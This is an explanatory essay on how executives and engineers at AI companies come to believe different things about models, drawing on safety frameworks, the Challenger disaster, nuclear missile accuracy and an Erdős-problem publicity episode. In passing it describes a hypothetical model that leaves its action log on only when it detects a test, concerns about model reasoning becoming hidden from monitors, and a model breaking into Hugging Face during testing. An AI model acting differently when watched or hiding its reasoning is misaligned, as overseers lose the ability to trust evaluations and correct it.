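# Gaps between executive and engineer beliefs about AI systems

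## Who believes what inside an AI company, and how it can be known

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People at different levels of such a company can disagree about what a model can do, how it might fail, or what goes on inside it. A belief gap is a disagreement of this kind between executives and engineers. An executive here is anyone with authority over budgets, releases or public statements. Some executives are founders or chief scientists with years of technical experience. An engineer here is anyone who builds, trains, tests or studies the system directly, including researchers and safety staff.

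The gap matters because executives decide when to release a model, but engineers make most of the observations that a good decision depends on. Knowing that the two groups disagree isn't enough to tell who is right. An executive who has read only a short summary may worry too little about a model, while an engineer who has spent a month on its worst failures may worry too much, or may have grown so used to its quirks that nothing seems alarming anymore.

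### What each layer of the company sees

Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then have to find out how the model behaves. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Knowledge about a model therefore starts as observation, mostly by people far removed from the company's leadership.

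The engineers who train a model see its training logs (running records of scores, errors and crashes) and try out half-finished versions of it. Each engineer sees only part of the work, so someone who cleans training data may never read a transcript from a test of weapons knowledge. Safety and evaluation teams run the tests for dangerous abilities, so they know the scores and what the scores leave out, such as how hard the testers tried and which runs failed for mundane reasons. Product managers work from launch memos, which cover matters such as running costs, early customers' complaints and when a rival is likely to release its product. Executives get summaries of all this, and they also know the revenue, the computing budget and what officials say in private, which few engineers do. The board sees what executives bring to it and whatever else it thinks to ask for. This is roughly the pattern,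 though companies differ in the details.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how evidence about a model reaches the company's decision-makers. Staff report on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the reports and recommends a course of action. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. The person making the final decision therefore receives a reasoned recommendation that condenses a large body of test runs. Engineers depend on summaries too. An employee who did not run the tests may request a summary of the results, minus highly sensitive material, and so may know less about that model than the executive does.

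Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal objections reach the people who decide whether to go ahead. In-house experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weak points in it, and the draft and their criticisms go to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear afterwards, but they must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that the company's models add relatively little to the danger other developers' models already pose. At least 200 employees receive the final report unredacted, so if they and the executives still disagree about the risks, it is unlikely to be because they had different versions of the report.

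These are written rules, and companies reorganise, so an outsider can't easily establish even which layers exist. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outsiders also lack access to the newest models. That same month, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks. The company had no plans to release it, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When an Anthropic engineer and an outside critic disagree about what AI can do, they may have different systems in mind. The same can happen within a company, between a researcher working on the next model and a sales executive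 demonstrating the last one. Such disagreements are belief gaps only if both people are talking about the same system.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Much of the paperwork in these decisions comes from safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three companies' early policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short.

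A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase the danger from existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and the company must also have safeguards in place during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human guidance.

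In practice, staff have to argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. Staff treat a one-time test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better prompting or tools might draw out more. OpenAI has also counted models as over a threshold only because it could not rule out that they were.

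OpenAI's statements about its Astra model show why the wording of a belief matters. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more testing, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. A one-line summary could easily blur the difference between being unable to rule something out and believing it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the text, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

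When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and the decision to release it. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each category of danger it tracks, and its reasoning, though it may redact material to protect safety or trade secrets. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's models together, including some that only staff can use, and Anthropic must explain in it whether the benefits justify the risks. Outsiders can learn a lot from both kinds of document, but these contain only what the company chose to state.

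### Ability, tendency and what happens inside

"What do you think of the model?" is too vague a question for comparing two people's answers. One person may be thinking of capability, meaning what the model can do with good prompting and suitable tools. The other may be thinking of what it tends to do in ordinary use, which the companies' documents call its propensities. A third kind of belief is about the model's internals, the learned numbers and computations that produce its behaviour. Research that tries to explain behaviour from these internals is called interpretability.

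In tests, a hypothetical model called Larch breaks into 41 of 50 practice networks, and an executive and an interpretability researcher both accept that figure. Evaluators then give Larch an easy way to switch off the program that logs its actions, and in 1,000 runs it never does. The executive concludes that training has produced a stable habit of leaving oversight alone. The researcher has examined the model's internal activity and found a pattern that appears when a prompt resembles a test. The pattern was strong in nearly all of those runs, and she suspects it is the reason Larch left the logging program on.

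The executive and the researcher agree about what Larch can do and what it has done so far. They disagree about the mechanism, which leads them to different forecasts for a customer's network, where the pattern may be inactive. The executive expects the log to stay on, while the researcher would not be surprised to find it off in 30 of 1,000 runs. Testing on another fifty practice networks wouldn't settle the disagreement, but suppressing the pattern and repeating the 1,000 runs might. The researcher could well be wrong, since the pattern may only track tidy formatting, which tests happen to have.

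Astra has prompted a dispute of this kind between OpenAI and outsiders, over its reasoning rather than its test scores. Axios (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reported that some researchers fear models' reasoning could move into a hidden layer where monitors can't follow it. OpenAI replied that this was not the case with Astra. It accepted that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and said it had not intended that.

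### Belief, values and authority

People can also agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about releasing it. Suppose the executive and the researcher both put the chance of a serious Larch incident in its first year at 2 per cent, but he thinks the good it will do justifies the risk and she doesn't. They differ in values, because they give different weight to the same danger, and more testing won't resolve that. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its Risk Reports, which separate the judgement that benefits justify risks from the assessment of the risks.

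An executive and an engineer may also agree on the facts and how to weigh them, but one of them has no power to act. For example, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without the group's participation. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A release over the group's objection therefore doesn't prove that the chief executive failed to understand the objection.

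Executives also say they lack authority. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes. Axios (2026) reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that both executives and researchers described a race they could not safely slow on their own. On this account, there is hardly a belief gap. It should be treated with some caution, because executives can slow their own company even if nobody can slow the field, and it is comfortable for them to believe they can't stop alone. The account also rests on a factual claim about what rivals would do, which engineers may not share.

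Staff complaints often mix claims about what executives believe with claims about what they value. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Several employees of frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were, which is a claim about belief. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a claim about values. A better briefing might correct executives' beliefs about the risks, but it would not change what they value.

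What people say in public, to a board or in a survey may not match what they privately believe. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) described how the companies had to convince investors that their businesses were sound and growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A statement written for both audiences is weak evidence of what the writer privately expects. Engineers also have audiences, including colleagues, future employers and, if they hold shares, the same investors.

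### Four kinds of evidence

Since nobody can observe beliefs directly, the case for or against a gap has to draw on four imperfect kinds of evidence.

Past industrial cases, such as the *Challenger* space shuttle accident of 1986, offer the most detail. After a disaster, investigators can collect memos and question witnesses, and can sometimes establish who knew what on which day. But people study these cases because they ended badly. When a manager overrules an engineer's warning and nothing breaks, no commission investigates. Accident reports therefore show that worried engineers are sometimes right, but not how often.

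Surveys include people who aren't worried, and anonymity reduces the pressure to give the expected answer. The main problems with surveys are small samples and leading questions. An AI company has few executives, so a handful of replies can swing the result for that group. A question such as "How far does leadership underestimate the risks?" assumes that leadership does underestimate them. When a company surveys its own staff, as Anthropic has done, it chooses both the questions and what to publish.

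Public statements are plentiful and carry dates, which makes them useful for checking what a company claimed before and after an event. But speakers aim them at an audience, and it is hard to guess which way they are slanted. An AI executive may play down a danger to calm regulators or play up a model's power to impress investors. Admissions of error deserve more weight. Constantin reported that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing, and that Pachocki said afterward that the company had underestimated what the model could do. His admission is hard to see as salesmanship, so it is fairly good evidence that at least some people at OpenAI held a mistaken belief about capability. It doesn't show whether anyone lower in the company had a more accurate one.

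Insider accounts come closest to showing who believes what inside an AI company, but they come mainly from people who object, since colleagues who largely agree with the leadership have little reason to contact a reporter. Axios (2026), in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, described staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies going public with grave concerns, some of them as they quit. Mills doesn't say how many employees thought executives were out of touch or how many would disagree, and because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how close each one was to the decisions. The companies' replies in the same article don't settle the question either, because they concern what the companies did, and the employees' complaint was about what executives believe. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays it had accepted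 in training a recent model to improve security.

Accident histories and insider accounts both tend to favour the engineer whose warning went unheeded, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. It would be stronger evidence if an executive with reason to reassure people and an engineer with reason to complain gave the same account of what each had believed before a release.

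## The view that distance from the work makes executives too certain

Managers and engineers can come to believe different things about a system even when nobody lies or withholds bad news. The engineers who built it know which shortcuts they took, which runs failed, and which settings they guessed. Managers see only the results, because most of these details are too dull for a summary and the engineers never wrote some of them down.

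Larch, the hypothetical model that broke into 41 of 50 practice networks, shows how this could happen. The engineer who ran the tests remembers that six of the networks shared a weak password, that she restarted nine runs after her tools crashed, and that Larch broke into only 34 networks with an earlier prompt. She would tell anyone who asked, but her executive reads "41 of 50", sees no reason to ask, and passes the number on to the board. He takes the result as true of Larch in general, while she ties it to the prompt, networks and tools she used. He is therefore more sure of the number than she is, even though both are honest and good at their jobs.

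The argument is about certainty, so it predicts excessive alarm as well as complacency. An executive who reads an alarming score without its caveats could just as easily become too sure that Larch is dangerous.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, gave the best-known account of this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He studied how people came to believe that a missile would land close to its target. Nobody could test an intercontinental missile on the route it would fly in a war, so every accuracy figure was partly inferred from other flights and from calculation.

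The engineers who produced the figures knew about those inferences and had some doubts. People who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures, such as officials who planned around them, had far fewer. Opponents of the missile programme, many of whom wanted a different weapon, doubted the figures most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users form a dip between the builders and the opponents, called the certainty trough. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, called it an oversimplification to expect confidence in a technology to fall steadily with distance from it. An AI executive resembles a committed user fairly closely, since the company's plans depend on the model and somebody else ran the tests.

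One opponent was Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, who favoured bombers. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) recounts how he made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue. Others drew different conclusions from the same doubt. An MIT OpenCourseWare discussion of MacKenzie's book quotes his list of these conclusions, which includes keeping manned bombers, cancelling the MX missile, guiding missiles by radio and fitting them with larger warheads. These people can't all have been following the evidence, and many probably knew what they wanted before they considered it.

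The main trouble with the graph is that its bottom axis mixes two things, as *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* points out. A builder and a committed user differ in how close they are to the tests, while a committed user and an opponent differ mostly in politics, such as which branch of the military they belong to. Goldwater wasn't obviously further from the test data than a general who trusted it. For AI companies, the comparison between builders and committed users matters most, and this criticism does little to weaken it.

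MacKenzie's evidence is historical, though, and he offered the curve as a schematic drawing. He didn't measure anyone's certainty on a scale, so the curve doesn't show how deep the trough is or how often it appears. It also doesn't show who was right, since a builder can doubt a figure that turns out to be correct.

### Feynman's numbers

The space shuttle comes close to being a case in which managers and engineers both estimated a risk and events then showed who was right. After *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates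 and management gave the lowest.

The figure of 1 in 100 began with a count of past rocket failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that ground controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. He looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's two boosters, and found that 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Many of those failures came early in a design's life, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought very careful inspection might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

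According to a lecture by Feynman (1987), NASA's senior officials told Ullian not to bother with the explosives because the chance of failure was 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

NASA management defended its confidence in a safety study from February 1985. Ullian had counted only uncrewed rockets, and management argued that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Management also cited NASA's history of success, although it had declined to count past failures. The study described a difference of philosophy, in which crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement and uncrewed ones used numerical probabilities. But the engineers themselves judged the risk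 to be about a thousand times higher than management did.

One of Feynman's examples shows how the doubt about a result can get lost. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the boosters. On one flight the erosion went a third of a radius deep, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". But the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. NASA also had a formula for predicting the damage, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice what it predicted. Anyone who had seen that scatter would have found a factor of three much less reassuring than someone who had only heard the phrase.

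The booster engineers had argued against launching Challenger in a teleconference the night before, and Feynman wanted to know whether engineers and managers disagreed as much about other parts of the shuttle. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, he asked three engineers and a manager, Mr Lovingood, to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 per cent confident, which astonished the engineers, and then allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

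Only four people took part in this exchange, and they answered a commissioner's question shortly after watching a shuttle explode. The engineers might have given a lower risk before the accident. Lovingood's figure of 1 in 100,000 was for the engines alone, but senior officials had given Ullian the same figure for the whole shuttle. Both can be right only if the rest of the shuttle carried no risk, so it seems unlikely that anyone had calculated either one.

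Some of the estimates in the appendix also fit the certainty trough badly. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the risk at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's engineers at Marshall, a step further from the work, put it at 1 in 300. Rocketdyne's figure was ten times management's, but Marshall's was about 33 times Rocketdyne's, so the manufacturer's engineers were proportionally closer to management than to the engineers at Marshall. Perhaps this is because Rocketdyne had a product to defend. The summary "engineers said 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000" therefore oversimplifies what Feynman found.

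### What the flight record supports

*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight carries the same risk *p*, the probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights is 25 × *p* × (1 − *p*)²⁴. This is about 0.20 with the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, and about 0.00025 with management's figure of 1 in 100,000. One loss in 25 flights was therefore nearly 800 times as probable if the engineers were right. Even someone who first thought management's figure was 100 times as likely to be correct should then have favoured the engineers' figure by about 8 to 1.

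This comparison is slightly unfair to management, since the commission existed only because a shuttle had been lost. The later flights are a better test. NASA flew 110 more and lost one of them, *Columbia*, in 2003. Those flights alone favour the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 over management's 1 in 100,000 by more than 300 to 1. The programme ended in 2011 with 2 losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which favours the engineers' estimate by roughly 260,000 to 1. The record rules out 1 in 100,000, but it can't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, because 1 in 50 fits about equally well.

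The engines caused neither loss. If the three engineers at Marshall were right about 1 in 200, there was about an even chance of completing 135 flights without losing a shuttle to engine failure. If the manager, Lovingood, was right, that was almost certain. So on Feynman's question, the record supports Lovingood's answer over theirs by about 2 to 1. That's very weak evidence, especially as NASA went on improving the engines, but the case for the engineers rests on the shuttle's overall record and not on the estimates they wrote down for Feynman.

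NASA's managers were wrong, but distance from the work may not have been the cause. Feynman offered two possible explanations. The managers may have exaggerated to keep the government's money coming, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they and the engineers communicated so poorly. Only the second explanation fits the view that distance made them too certain.

The shuttle's software also counts against a simple version of the view. Its managers were no closer to the code than other managers were to the boosters, yet Feynman found that they and the engineers communicated well and kept their standards up. A separate group tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated errors found in testing as serious. People who hadn't written the software therefore had a regular way to learn of doubts about it. Even so, some managers had begun to suggest cutting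 back the tests as an unnecessary expense.

Distance could also make a manager too harsh. Feynman met an official at Kennedy Space Center who believed his workers had ignored the manual while forcing a booster section back into shape, and who was sad that workers weren't what they used to be. He had never talked to them about it directly, and didn't know that they had followed the manual exactly and that the manual was wrong.

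### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 a qualification dropped out of an AI company's public statements, and the posts show where. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left a huge number of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved. A problem marked "open" may already have been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) explains that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

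OpenAI's GPT-5 was very good at that search. Two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, gave it a screenshot of Problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The model found solutions to ten problems this way.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) sets out what happened next. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "solved" Problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago." It was a joke, but the qualification was all there. Sellke, who also works at OpenAI, then wrote about ten problems that were "listed as open", which was accurate for readers who knew what the website meant by the word. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, turned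 this into "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that they had all been open for decades. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted it.

Weil most likely took "listed as open" to mean "unsolved", as most people would. He had little to gain from a claim that the website's owner could refute as soon as he saw it. Outsiders can't be sure of this, and someone with a product to promote also has less reason to check good news. But such a misreading fits the distance view, because Weil saw the sentence without having the knowledge the researchers had to read it correctly.

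The researchers were also partly to blame. Bubeck also wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions", and The Decoder noted that he chose this ambiguous phrase although he knew what the model had done. He later said people had misunderstood him and that his original joke had been obvious. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus wrote that he didn't believe this. Whether or not Bubeck meant to mislead, distance can't explain his wording, because he was as close to the work as anybody.

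Many other people close to the work have mistaken an existing solution for a new one. Bubeck and colleagues describe two researchers who were thrilled when GPT-5 proved half of a result they had wondered about for years, until they learned that the same proof had appeared in a paper nearly three years earlier. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, announced that AI had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Avoiding this mistake takes knowledge of the mathematical literature, which people don't necessarily gain by working with models.

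The researchers restored the qualification when they wrote up the October work in a paper the following month. They reported "previously published solutions to 10 problems" and said they had newly settled one other, number 848, using an idea from GPT-5 and suggestions from people on Bloom's website. Weil was one of the paper's fourteen authors.

Something similar happened in August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its Astra model. The press release described the problems as having seen no progress for at least a decade. But the key step in solving one of them, a question about how well simpler groups can approximate a given group, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, told Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI's mathematicians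 had done their best to credit those ideas in their paper, and he blamed the company's publicity operation for the exaggeration. OpenAI corrected the release. Again the mathematicians were criticized too, as Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complained that their paper had used an argument of his without credit.

The October episode is evidence of how a claim spread through a company, not of what AI can do now. Quanta Magazine reported that by January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution, and that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Astra's ten results in August included solutions to three more Erdős problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding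 AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

### Executives who are scientists

One objection to this comparison is that AI executives are closer to the work than NASA managers were. Many of them trained as scientists, some helped invent the methods their companies use, and they talk to the models every day. An AI executive who doubts a claim about a model's coding can test it in ten minutes, whereas a shuttle manager had no such quick way to check a reliability figure.

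Technical training alone doesn't seem to protect executives much from overconfidence. Just before he gave his estimate, Lovingood assured Feynman that there was no gap between managers and engineers over the engines, because "although I'm now a manager, I was trained as an engineer." Weil also had a technical background, having studied physics. A technical education helps people understand caveats, but only if the caveats reach them. In the Erdős case, spending an hour on Bloom's website would have helped more than having a doctorate.

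Daily use is a better answer, and it probably narrows the gap over what a model can do in ordinary work. But MacKenzie's most certain group consisted of users, and daily use helps much less with rare failures. If a model does something alarming once in 10,000 requests, an executive who sends it 40 requests every working day will send about 10,000 in a year and have a better than one in three chance of never seeing the problem. Customers who send ten million requests a day will trigger it about a thousand times a day. A year of pleasant experience is therefore hardly any evidence of safety from a failure this rare, though it feels like strong evidence.

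Closeness also depends on the piece of work. A chief scientist may understand a model's training better than anyone else in the company and still know its biological weapons tests only from a summary. The chief scientist is then an insider on the first question and a committed user on the second, but may not notice the difference because both concern the same model and seem familiar.

Executives do learn from being wrong. By January 2026 Weil was speaking more cautiously, according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. Asked about groundbreaking new discoveries, he said he didn't think the models could make them yet, though he was optimistic. Four months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Modesty doesn't necessarily make an executive more accurate, but Weil had at least allowed for such a result.

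### What the view predicts

If distance from the work makes executives too certain, they should be more certain than engineers about both a model's abilities and its safety. For example, an executive might estimate that Larch would break into 39 to 43 of 50 new networks, while an engineer might estimate 25 to 46. The executive should also give a narrower range for how often Larch would switch off its own log. The difference in certainty should shrink if the executive spends a day reading raw transcripts. It should also shrink when the question is about a rival's model that neither of them has worked on, since both are then equally distant from the work.

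Public statements, such as Tesla's promises about self-driving cars, are a poor test of this view, because an executive who knows better may still have a reason to sound certain. An anonymous survey would be a stricter test. If distance from the work makes executives too certain, they should be just as certain in a survey, where they have nothing to gain from investors or regulators by sounding sure.

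## The view that warnings weaken on their way up

An executive can also be wrong because people lower down didn't pass on everything they knew. On this view, executives would share their engineers' worries if they heard them, but each person who passes bad news up makes it a little milder or leaves part of it out. It may no longer sound like bad news by the time it reaches the top.

Suppose the interpretability researcher who has doubts about the hypothetical model Larch tells her team lead that it may leave its log on only when it detects a test. He half believes her and doesn't want to seem alarmist, so he writes that there is "preliminary evidence of test awareness". The head of safety has to fit thirty items on one page and lists this one under "ongoing research". Nobody has lied, but the chief executive reads the page without learning what the researcher fears, and sees no reason to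 delay the release.

### Why people soften bad news

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested it in 1970 with 36 people. Each heard an experimenter announce that an absent participant should call home for some news, which was good about half the time and bad otherwise. After the experimenters left, an actor playing the absent participant walked in. All but one of the 36 mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82 per cent also told the actor so, but when it was bad only 26 per cent did.

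These people had no part in causing the news and no boss to please. An engineer who reports that her own team's safeguard has failed has more to lose, so the effect may well be stronger in a company.

Researchers disagree about the motive. Dibble (2008) reports in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* that most earlier experiments suggested people keep quiet to avoid looking bad, but most of those experiments involved strangers. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had seen a close friend's exam result. Among the 309 whose answers counted, average reluctance to share it was 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did. An imagined exam result is very different from a launch review, so the finding may not apply at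 work. If it does, a rule against punishing messengers won't do much to help a team lead who dreads upsetting a founder with the news that two years of work have gone wrong.

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described a different mechanism, uncertainty absorption, which doesn't depend on fear or embarrassment. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion, so the next person can't easily check it. Good and bad news lose their caveats equally readily this way, so uncertainty absorption, like distance, would make executives overconfident without making them overly optimistic.

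Ambition could make reports too cheerful. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs argued that officials exaggerate information that reflects well on them and play down the rest, partly because the person reading their reports also controls their promotion. He added that superiors know this and correct for it. For example, a manager who expects every schedule to be optimistic might add two months. But a manager who discounts everyone's reports will also discount those of an honest engineer.

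In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken traced silence across whole organisations to managers who fear criticism and assume that they know best and that employees are self-interested. Such managers give employees few ways to object and react badly to objections. Employees then talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or a waste of time. An engineer can pick up this belief from colleagues in her first month, without ever being punished for speaking up. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had at some time kept a concern from a supervisor.

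### The arithmetic of six levels

Losses compound quickly in a tall hierarchy. If managers at each of six levels pass on half the concerns they hear, only one in 64 of the concerns engineers raise reaches the top.

The assumption that each level passes on only half of the important items is probably too pessimistic. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) collected results from experiments in which people played subordinates and supervisors, and independent judges marked the important items. Subordinates passed on 63 and 77 per cent of those items in two experiments on research and development projects, and 72 per cent in a study set in a personnel department. Over six levels, those rates would leave 6, 21 and 14 per cent.

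The experiments covered only one step, so the six-level figures are extrapolations. They assume that a vice-president drops items at the same rate as a junior engineer and that alarming items are dropped as often as others. Many AI companies also have fewer than six levels between an engineer and the chief executive. If there were two levels and each passed on 72 per cent of items, about half would get through. Some filtering is necessary, as Barndt points out. But in the research and development experiments, 15 to 17 per cent of what subordinates sent up was unimportant, so they weren't dropping important items just to save their supervisors' time.

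### The night before *Challenger*

The *Challenger* teleconference of 27 January 1986 is probably the best-documented case of a warning that didn't reach the top. The warning came from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and reported to Stanley Reinartz. Above Reinartz were Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the events of that night from their testimony.

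That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that temperatures at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would harden in the cold and seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a hardened O-ring to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

At 5.45 pm Eastern time, Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall by telephone. Two managers on the call understood it differently. Judson Lovingood, who later told Feynman he was 100 per cent confident in the main engines, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and told Reinartz to warn Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions, so he didn't warn Aldrich.

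A larger teleconference began at 8.45. Boisjoly and his colleagues showed that the worst leak of soot past the seals had come on the coldest flight so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Someone replied that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, still recommended against launching below 53°F.

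George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

At about 10.30 Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty, so NASA's managers couldn't hear what followed. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision.

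Thiokol came back at 11 pm and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Around midnight, he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about a storm that had hit the ships sent to recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. At 5 am they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and settled it. *Challenger* launched later that morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

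Aldrich, Moore and two other senior officials told the commission that they hadn't known Thiokol had objected. Mulloy said that the O-rings were a matter for his level, which settled many problems without telling Aldrich, and that no launch rule had been broken. The commission found that Marshall's management tended to keep serious problems to itself instead of passing them up.

The weakening of warnings explains what Aldrich and Moore believed well, but it explains what Mulloy and Hardy believed much less well. Mulloy and Hardy listened to the engineers directly for most of two hours, looked at their charts and thought the data didn't support the recommendation. They missed the argument during the break, but even during it Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept telling Mulloy and Reinartz in person that they should delay. Thiokol's managers had heard the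 warning too. Mason was in the room with Boisjoly, and the commission concluded that the managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

Lund gave another reason. Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but he testified that on that night he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove the boosters would fail, and couldn't. People can hear a warning in full and still reject it if they demand proof that the failure will happen.

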